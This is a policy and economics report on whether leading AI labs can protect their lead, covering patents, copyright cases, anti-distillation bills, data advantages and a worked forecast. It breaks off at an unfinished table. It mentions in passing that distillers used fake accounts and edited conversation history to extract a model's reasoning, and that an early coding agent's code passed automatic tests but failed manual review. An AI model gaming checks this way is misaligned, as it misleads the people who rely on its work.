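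A method can stay in use longer than the models built with it, though, so a late patent may still have value. Google first applied for a patent on the transformer in 2017 and received it in October 2019, after OpenAI had built GPT-1 and GPT-2 on the same design. The transformer later became the basis of most leading language models, but Google's patent didn't stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta from using it.

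Google has patented widely, from chips to training methods. OpenAI started later, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found no sign that it had applied for patents on its research before 2023. Its early patents covered features such as inserting text into a document, making images from descriptions and connecting a chatbot to other software. Patenting such features gives away little, since customers can already see much of what they do, but patenting a secret training method would reveal it to rivals, who could use it in their own data centres without the patent's owner finding out. An American patent also doesn't cover training in China.

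Patent counts are a poor guide to who is ahead in AI. WIPO counted more than 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023, about six times as many as from the United States, yet American companies had the best models.

### Copyright in code and weights

Copyright applies automatically, but it protects a program's text, not the method behind it. It also requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court ruled that Thaler could not register a picture because he had listed his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office holds that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of what a model produces, although people can own the parts they write, edit or arrange creatively.

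Copyright may not fully protect much of the leading labs' code. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, and the company's copyright may cover only the human contributions. If such code leaked, Anthropic could sue the person who took it for trade secret theft, but it would have more difficulty stopping strangers who later found the code online. AI also makes copyright easier to avoid, because a follower can have agents write a new program with the same functions. The new program generally doesn't infringe the copyright if the agents don't copy the original's text.

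Weights are a harder case than code. They are billions of numbers that an automatic procedure sets during training. People choose the model's design and the training data but not the numbers, and American courts have not settled whether weights have an author.

The licences for open-weight models may depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint investigation of Chinese models (2026) found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a company that gets them from someone else and never accepts the licence may owe the developer nothing.

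Chinese courts have been more willing to protect what AI produces. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices in the prompts and settings. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that had copied the structure and parameters of one of its AI models. The court relied on unfair competition law, which avoids the question of authorship. A Chinese lab may therefore have a clearer claim to its weights at home than an American lab has in the United States.

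### Terms that forbid building a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers but still forbid this use. The restriction is a promise the customer makes to the lab, so a company that buys saved answers from a third party, as SenseTime allegedly did, may not have made that promise.

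An American lab that sues over distillation also has to show that the rival's model was trained on its own model's answers. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that this is hard to prove under trade secret law, and that computer fraud law is difficult to enforce against people abroad. Copyright law may create another obstacle. In 2024 a federal judge rejected an attempt by the social network X to use its terms of service to stop a company from collecting public posts. He held that X was trying to create a private version of copyright in material it didn't own. A lab that doesn't own its model's answers might face the same objection, though its case would be stronger if the rival had used false accounts or broken through access controls.

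European law voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from studying how a program behaves to learn the ideas behind it. It is unclear whether this helps a company that trains a model on a cloud service's answers.

China amended its unfair competition law in 2025 to forbid businesses from obtaining other companies' data through fraud or by bypassing technical controls. As written, the law could cover distillation through fake accounts. But an American lab would have to win in a Chinese court, and China IP Law Update reports that the US trade representative still considered China's progress on enforcing intellectual property slow in 2026.

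For now, these terms are useful mainly for justifying the closure of accounts, which a lab can do immediately. They probably restrain American start-ups more than Chinese labs. A start-up has assets that an American court can reach and investors who would worry about a lawsuit, while a Chinese lab using false names mostly risks losing its accounts.

### New laws against distillation

Members of Congress want to punish distillation without relying on lawsuits. In April, two House Republicans introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which would apply to foreign companies that extract a closed American model's abilities to build or improve another model. A company would be covered if it did this by getting around access controls, using fraudulent accounts or breaking terms that specifically forbid such training.

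As introduced, the bill sets out three main steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department identifies the companies responsible and the networks that sell them accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers, which can stay online for up to five years.
3. The president may freeze their American assets, and officials vote on whether to add companies caught in later attacks to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

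Officials could infer a company's purpose from the number and pattern of its queries, or from how those queries matched the development of its own model. They would not have to prove how much the answers had helped, which is the hardest part of a lawsuit. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

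Critics think the definition is too broad. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports concerns that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, so that the list doesn't depend on accusations from American labs.

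The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. The White House issued a memorandum against foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

A second, milder bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

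The Entity List may not deter distillation much. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025 and still produced GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability Anthropic compared to that of Mythos. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the government had not added any company to the list for distillation by October 2026.

Technical defences have had clearer effects. Zhou describes a new Anthropic safeguard that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. Such safeguards reportedly helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. An American rule on overseas computing power that took effect on 19 November could push the release into 2027, according to a person cited by The Business Times.

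A new law could still help labs coordinate these defences. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies can't solve this problem alone. Z.ai, for example, reportedly switched from Anthropic's model to a less protected American one. The House bill would create a confidential channel for labs to share information about attacks with the government.

### China's draft export controls

China is also trying to limit the spread of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not providing access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases,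 and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* counts 40 new items on the registration list, which also covers biotechnology and solar power.

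The draft would mostly restrict unpublished know-how, so it would do little to stop American labs from using ideas that Chinese labs have published, such as the one behind Kimi K3. The House committee's report mentions that Beijing has considered a stronger measure, restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. American labs would then learn less from Chinese ones, but Chinese labs would also lose foreign customers whose payments help fund their research.

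### Incumbents or followers

One view is that intellectual property law favours incumbents. They can afford patents and long lawsuits, and officials who decide on sanctions listen to them. Trade secret law also suits a lab that automates its research, because it requires neither a human inventor nor publication to protect what the lab's AI discovers.

Others think followers gain because the law is so slow. Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that countries such as China may prefer to stay six to twelve months behind and copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost. He fears that they could then overtake America if its market falters. The copying strategy is plausible, but the argument that followers could then overtake is weaker, because a country that had saved money by not buying chips or building up its own research could not quickly make up for lacking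 them.

A leading American AI company can use intellectual property law against a domestic start-up, or against an employee who leaves with its files. It can do much less against a Chinese lab, so the law probably does more to protect leading companies from new American competitors than to protect the American lead over China.

The estimated catch-up rate gives a rough idea of what stronger enforcement might add to the lead. If new laws reduced Chinese labs' copying by a fifth and nothing else changed, the gap would eventually grow from 8 ECI points to 10, and the lead from about seven months to eight and a half. A reduction of that size is a generous assumption, given the record so far.

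Faster AI research would make slow enforcement even less useful. Ding was sentenced 30 months after his indictment. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier advances about 35 points in that time. If the pace doubled and the courts took just as long, it would advance about 70 points.

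## Judging whether access to data protects the leader

A leading lab doesn't need a court to protect data that nobody else has, but only some of its training data is exclusive. The table lists types of data from easiest to hardest for rivals to get.

| Type of data | How a rival gets it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Downloads it | Little for the raw text, plus the work of filtering it |
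| Data that models generate | Runs its own model | Computing power |
| Books, news and other protected works | Buys copies or licences | From a few dollars for a used book to hundreds of millions for a big publisher's archive |
| Tasks made by experts | Hires experts or buys from the suppliers that leaders use | Billions of dollars a year across the industry |
| Records of how people use a product | Attracts its own users | Often years of running a service at a loss |

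The expert-made tasks are mainly for reinforcement learning. Labs pay doctors, scientists and programmers to write problems with worked answers. They also commission copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for agents to practise on. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated that two large suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had yearly revenue of around $1 billion. That is a lot for a start-up, but little next to the $50 billion OpenAI committed to computing for 2026. The suppliers also work for several labs, so a rival can buy similar tasks unless the leader pays for exclusive ones.

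### How much of AI progress comes from data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing power and better algorithms. Millidge argues that much of what they count as better algorithms is really better data. His main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025. Its design and training setup are almost the same as those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training dataset that is closer to the tasks models are tested on. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because it includes better data.

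Millidge was fairly sure of this from experience but offered no detailed evidence. He suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. It combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

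The models in this experiment were tiny, trained with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, so careful filtering may help them more than large ones. Better designs also made very large training runs possible, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure. Gundlach and colleagues gave most of the credit to design changes, but they measured how well models predict text, which may miss much of the benefit of better data on practical tasks.

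Even if Millidge is right, data may not protect the leader. All the text collections in the experiment were public, and most were filtered versions of the same web crawl, so followers could use them too. Distillation may also work better if progress comes mostly from data, because a model's answers can be used as training data. Z.ai used Claude to clean up text, which is the kind of work that produced the 12-fold gain.

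Recursive self-improvement could make improving training data much faster. Ryan Greenblatt points out that many past improvements in data look like ones that automated researchers could find by trial and error, filtering the text in different ways and checking which version trains the best model. But there is a limit to how much filtering can gain from a fixed amount of text. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data among what could hold back self-improvement, though they also cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data.

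### What copyright adds to the price of entry

Four American lawsuits will largely determine what a newcomer must pay for books, news and other copyrighted works. The main dispute is over fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

| Case | Main result | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
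| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Training was fair use, on the evidence presented | Claims about sharing pirated books continue |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copying a direct competitor's material was not fair use | An appeals court upheld the ruling in September |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | None yet on fair use | Awaiting a ruling |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic then settled and will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

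A newcomer could pay far less than Anthropic did by buying printed books and scanning them for training, which Alsup also held that Anthropic could do. At $20 each, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, plus the scanning. But the settlement came before any appeal, so other courts don't have to follow Alsup.

*Kadrey* leaves more doubt. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta could train its Llama models on thirteen authors' books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, meaning very different in purpose from the original, so the authors had to win decisively on harm to their market, but they had presented no evidence of it. Chhabria warned that authors with better evidence might often win, for example by showing that AI-written books were crowding out their own.

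The authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They are also still suing Meta for allegedly sharing pirated books while downloading them. Meta says any sharing was an unavoidable part of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, but Van der Sar notes in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense* that a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent it. A related case against Meta goes to trial on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

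*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* is the clearest example of data protecting an incumbent. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Ross, a start-up, had about ten million court opinions that anyone could use, but it needed examples of which passages answer which legal questions. Its contractors took many of those questions from Westlaw's headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had itself used its headnotes to train an AI search tool.

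Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing opinions and generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this difference from generative AI, but that lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach soon. Writing for a group of copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks the ruling threatens the large labs (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that it harms fair use. For now, the ruling mostly helps companies with their own specialised data, such as legal and medical publishers, few of which are AI labs.

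*New York Times v. OpenAI* involves the most money. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. Damages would be about $32 billion at $3,000 a work, as in *Bartz*, or about $8 billion at $750, the usual legal minimum for a registered work. The total could be much lower, because the court has already narrowed some claims and might count a collection of articles as one work.

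The Justice Department backed OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in September, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the court to accept a brief arguing that the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably was not.

### Did early collectors get a bargain?

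Anthropic downloaded the pirated books in 2021 and 2022. The settlement is about twice what the company had raised from investors by mid-2022, so it could not have paid that much then. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending as much as the settlement on computing and infrastructure every two weeks. Taking the books first and paying later worked much like a cheap loan. A newcomer that did the same today would probably be sued much sooner.

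Early collectors also gathered web text before many sites tried to keep AI companies out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that within about a year, websites had fully restricted 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text. But Common Crawl, a nonprofit, still offers its old copies of the web for free. A newcomer is therefore missing mainly recent text from the restricted sites, which it can try to license. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

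If courts decide that training requires a licence, incumbents could lose billions of dollars in damages and still end up better protected from competition. They can afford many large licensing agreements, while most start-ups can't afford one. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, supported OpenAI's side in the *Times* case, which suggests that it also sees a licensing requirement as a danger to start-ups. Chinese labs would avoid most of the cost if they trained in China, so a strict ruling could protect American leaders from American start-ups while helping their Chinese rivals. If OpenAI wins, the cost of entry will stay low, and collecting data early will have given the leaders little lasting advantage.

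### RAND's deployment flywheel

Records of use are the hardest data for a rival to buy, and they are the basis of the deployment flywheel in RAND's model of two economies. Better AI gets more use, and more use produces data and experience that make the AI better. If hardware is plentiful and technology doesn't reinforce itself directly, the gap between leader and follower widens when

βρ > λxλz

- **β** is how much wider use speeds up improvement in the technology.
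- **ρ** is how much better technology speeds up the spread of AI through the economy.
- **λx** is how the technology gap changes by itself (negative if it tends to close).
- **λz** is the equivalent term for the gap in use.

In RAND's flywheel scenario, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side, βρ, is 0.81, and the right side, λxλz, is 0.04. The logarithmic gap therefore eventually doubles about once a year, even though each part of it would shrink on its own.

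RAND attributed only two of the 2,024 simulations that ended in a hundredfold income gap to the flywheel alone, partly because of how it classified them. It attributed all 1,942 runs with a positive λx to self-reinforcing technology, even if the flywheel also contributed. In another 80, the use of AI had outgrown the supply of hardware by the time RAND identified the cause. The leader then had to keep buying chips for the gap to grow, so RAND counted those runs as reinvestment loops.

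The condition is easy to meet in the simulations. When λx is negative, a random draw from RAND's ranges satisfies it about 86% of the time. Even the stable-gap scenario satisfies it, with 0.08 on the left and 0.02 on the right, but a shortage of hardware keeps that gap from growing. The figure of two therefore reflects the supply of chips more than the effect of data. It also isn't evidence of the flywheel's real strength, because RAND had no measurements of β or ρ and drew both evenly from 0 to 1.

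The flywheel is harder to start between AI companies, which copy one another faster than RAND assumes for whole economies. The copying rate estimated earlier from the gap between American and Chinese models would make λx about −1.0 a year. If λz stays at −0.2, the right side rises from 0.04 to 0.20, so β and ρ, if equal, would each have to exceed about 0.45. At that value of β, a company with twice its rival's usage would pull ahead by roughly 36% a year from usage alone, ignoring copying.

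Having the biggest audience hasn't kept OpenAI in first place on the ECI, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that large. Its chat records may well have improved its models, but not by enough to outweigh its rivals' efforts.

### What coding agents learn from their users

Coding tools should produce better data than general chat, because users show whether the help worked when they accept a change, edit it, undo it or ask again. Cursor has published some of the best evidence that this data improves a model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trained Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, on whether users accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%.

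That is a real improvement, but it is in a narrow skill and on the measure Cursor trained for. It also didn't require an enormous lead in users. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needed about two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next update. A rival with a tenth of the traffic could collect as much data in less than a day. Beyond some point, extra users probably add little to this kind of training, though they still help with rare problems and unusual programming languages.

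The largest labs also want this data. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, and it keeps the data for up to five years if they agree. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' data by default, so much of the most valuable professional work is unavailable for training. A lab that leads in sales to businesses may therefore have a smaller data advantage than its revenue suggests.

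Anthropic's strength in software engineering is equally consistent with a data flywheel, in which programmers' use of Claude improves the model and attracts more programmers, and with the company's early focus on coding. A lab could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with usage records and one without, and publishing the difference in performance. If the gain kept growing with the number of users, the leader's larger user base would be a serious advantage.

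### Models that set their own tasks

Where a program can check the answer, a lab may not need users to supply the problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues trained a single model both to break software and to repair it:

1. The model receives a working program and explores its code.
2. It inserts a bug and writes tests that expose the bug.
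3. It tries to repair the program, and the tests determine whether it has succeeded.
4. It learns from the results and moves on to harder bugs.

The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model did better than a version trained on problems described by people. The method needs real programs to start from, but the internet has millions of them.

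Self-generated data weakens the advantage of having many users, because a follower can generate it too. It may strengthen the advantage of having more chips and a better model. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models write and solve their own programming puzzles, without any human-made problems at this stage of training. Average scores across coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion, and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. If that pattern held for frontier models, the leader would gain more than a follower from the same technique, but three small models from one family are too little evidence to tell whether it does.

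The method works much less well where checking is slow or depends on judgement. No program can quickly check whether a legal strategy was wise or a company's reorganisation worked. A model can grade its own answers in such fields, but it may then learn to repeat its mistakes more persuasively. Software has this problem too. METR found that an early agent's code passed automatic tests but not manual review. Records of which changes experienced programmers kept would help to fill that gap, so usage data is probably most useful where automatic checks are weakest.

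AI research needs both kinds of data. A program can measure whether new training code runs faster, but choosing a good research question takes judgement, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at choosing one. A leading lab has records of its researchers making such choices, including the ideas they dropped and the experiments that failed. Rivals can't buy these records or extract them from the lab's models. Anthropic has used some of its own such records to test Claude's research judgement.

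If training on such records improved that judgement, the records could become the leader's best-protected data. Each generation of models would help with more research and so produce more records for training the next. No lab has published evidence that this works, and followers are building up their own records.

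## Turning the estimates into a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast that "Anthropic will stay ahead", because "ahead" can mean too many things. A question that can be settled names a measure and a date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record in November 2026, so one such question is whether Anthropic will have the highest ECI score on 31 December 2028, and by how many months. It still needs rules for doubtful cases:

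- **Models.** Count only models that the public can use by 31 December 2028, with the scores Epoch AI has published by 31 January 2029.
- **Ties.** A difference of one point or less is a tie, and a tie counts as "no".
- **Months.** Take the best rival model on 31 December 2028 and count the months since Anthropic's best model was last no better than it.
- **Changes to the index.** If Epoch replaces the ECI, use the replacement. If it stops publishing scores, cancel the question.

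Questions about automated research need the same care. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. The system did so after a single prompt, but the new model was far less capable than the system itself. "AI trains another AI by itself" has therefore already happened in a loose sense, so a useful question has to require that the new model be better than the system that trained it.

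First place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and at that pace it will change about a dozen more times before the end of 2028. After that many changes, today's ranking is useful mainly for identifying strong contenders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place recently, which suggests a starting estimate of about one in three for Anthropic. A slightly lower estimate of about 30% seems fair because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and unreleased models can't raise its public score. If Anthropic does lead, its margin will likely be one to three months.

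### A worked example

One country's lead over another is longer and changes more slowly, so it suits a full calculation better. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The leader starts six months ahead and gains 14 ECI points a year, so the gap is 7 points. The follower gains 7 points a year from its own research and also copies. The feedback from AI to AI research can go three ways over the next two years:

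- **Fading (25%).** Ideas get harder to find, and the leader slows to 10 points a year. The follower, which still has easier problems to solve, stays at 7.
- **Steady (40%).** Neither pace changes.
- **Accelerating (35%).** The leader speeds up to 28 points a year. The follower's weaker models help it less, and its own research reaches only 10.

A pace of 28 points a year is plausible. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's internal index rising about 29 points a year, up from about 15, although that index is not the same as Epoch's.

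The copying rate either stays at about 1.0 a year (60%) or halves to 0.5 (40%) because leading labs withhold their best models and block distillation. If *v* is the leader's pace, *a* the follower's own pace and δ the copying rate, the gap moves towards *G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ. After two years it is

gap = *G* + (7 − *G*) × e^(−2δ)

and the lead in months is 12 × gap / *v*. With accelerating feedback and a copying rate of 1.0, for example, *G* is 18, the gap is 16.5 points and the lead is 7.1 months.

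| Feedback | Copying rate | Probability | Gap after two years | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.0 | 15% | 3.5 points | 4.2 months |
| Fading | 0.5 | 10% | 6.4 points | 7.6 months |
| Steady | 1.0 | 24% | 7.0 points | 6.0 months |
| Steady | 0.5 | 16% | 11.4 points | 9.8 months |
| Accelerating | 1.0 | 21% | 16.5 points | 7.1 months |
| Accelerating | 0.5 | 14% | 25.3 points | 10.9 months |
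| **Weighted average** | | **100%** | **11.7 points** | **7.4 months** |

The lead in time grows by less than a quarter, while the lead in capability grows by about two-thirds.

Release dates and measurement errors can move a lag by months, so a forecast needs a range around the average. Adding a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three months to each row gives a 64% chance that the lead is at least six months at the end of 2028. The chance that it exceeds a year is 11%, and the chance that the follower is ahead is 2%. The 2% figure is too low because the calculation leaves out theft and any decision by the leader to stop.

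### Which input matters most

The copying rate has the largest effect on the lead in months. The average lead is 5.9 months if copying continues at its present rate and 9.6 if that rate halves. It is 5.6 months if feedback fades and 8.6 if feedback accelerates. Feedback has the largest effect on the gap in points, which grows from about 5 points to 20 if feedback accelerates instead of fading, but only from 9 to 15 if the copying rate halves. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of lead matters before deciding what to research.

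The accelerating case also implicitly assumes that AI doesn't help the follower copy the leader. If the copying rate doubled to 2.0 in that case, the lead would be under four months, shorter than it is today.

The inputs may also be linked. A leader whose models speed up its research has more reason to keep them to itself, so slow copying is more likely in the accelerating case. Raising the probability of slow copying to 60% in that case and lowering it to 30% in the other two barely changes the average but makes a lead of more than a year slightly more likely.

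### When the leader chooses to wait

The example assumes that no one slows down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, hoping to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

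*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies that would, among other things, make a lab wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. If rivals didn't wait and the leader's progress stopped completely, the leader would lose a third to a half of a six-month lead.

The wait would set the lab back much less today, because it could keep doing research with its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast. A lab that uses the old model for 90 days then loses about 11 days of progress. If the figures were 2 and 4, it would lose 45 days. The rule would therefore set a lab back most once AI adds a lot to research, which is also when a leader would be most tempted to break it.

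Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own and may lengthen it. It has also delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

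The delay of at least six weeks is the larger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could use up most of a two-month lead over OpenAI, though Anthropic can keep running experiments during it.

Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course to destroy the world should delay whether or not its rivals do. By his count, a 14-day wait for each of six generations of Claude would total only 84 days.

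How long the United States can wait depends on its lead over China. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. That is plausible for one 90-day wait. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September is longer than the whole lead, so it would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or for lack of chips.

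### Would such a law protect the leaders?

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the waiting period regulatory capture. He meant that the companies wanted rules that suited them. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

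The waiting period itself is poorly suited to protecting a leader. It would slow companies with much stronger new models but not those further behind, which would narrow the lead. Leaders might still want it if it applied to their closest rivals, but it wouldn't keep out a start-up.

Sacks has a better argument about the threshold for regulation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection to a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Such a run costs about $22 million at the prices used earlier for a run ten times larger, and many start-ups can afford that. Audits and risk assessments would be a heavier burden for them than for Anthropic. But Jared Kaplan wrote in his December 2026 post for Anthropic that most Claude models released that year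 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would have exempted them. A threshold based on measured capability would avoid both problems.

Constantin reported in September that Sacks preferred to rely on product liability (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Congress and Trump were not rushing to act then either (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Since then, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all asked for limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), and the midterm elections have changed the balance of power in Washington. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to American waiting rules that cause a total delay of two months by the end of 2028, with no matching delay in China, the expected lead falls by half a month, from 7.4 months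 to 6.9.

### Conitzer's game

Whether rivals would wait too is a question for game theory. Conitzer models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. It also does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, the damage may add up to 2*r*, or it may stay at *r* because the danger is either real for everyone or for no one. His payoffs lead to four different situations:

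| Expected damage | If the damage adds up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below ½ | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts | Stag Hunt |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the outcome where neither starts to the one where both do. A promise to wait is therefore worth little without enforcement. In the Stag Hunt, each player is content to wait as long as the other does, but starts if it expects the other to start. Verification might then be enough, which makes the tools requested in the employees' letter more valuable.

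Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbours who light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would do it alone, but each does it because the other's candles could burn the house down anyway. He suspects that AI companies could end up in this position out of habit, having always pushed ahead with weaker systems.

The model has no reward for being first. In the Stag Hunt with *r* = 3/2, a player who starts alone gets −1/2, and each player gets 0 if both wait. If starting alone also brought a lasting lead worth more than 1/2, starting would be the better choice whatever the other player did, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. So believing that an early lead lasts can make a joint pause harder, even if the belief is wrong.

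### Published forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of research automation can help set the probabilities for the three feedback cases, but they don't all measure the same thing. In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) how likely it was that AI progress would become roughly three times as fast by 2029. Both groups thought it unlikely. In May 2026, Jack Clark forecast a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

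The AI Futures Project forecasts the earliest date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

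| Forecast | What it implies for leads | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
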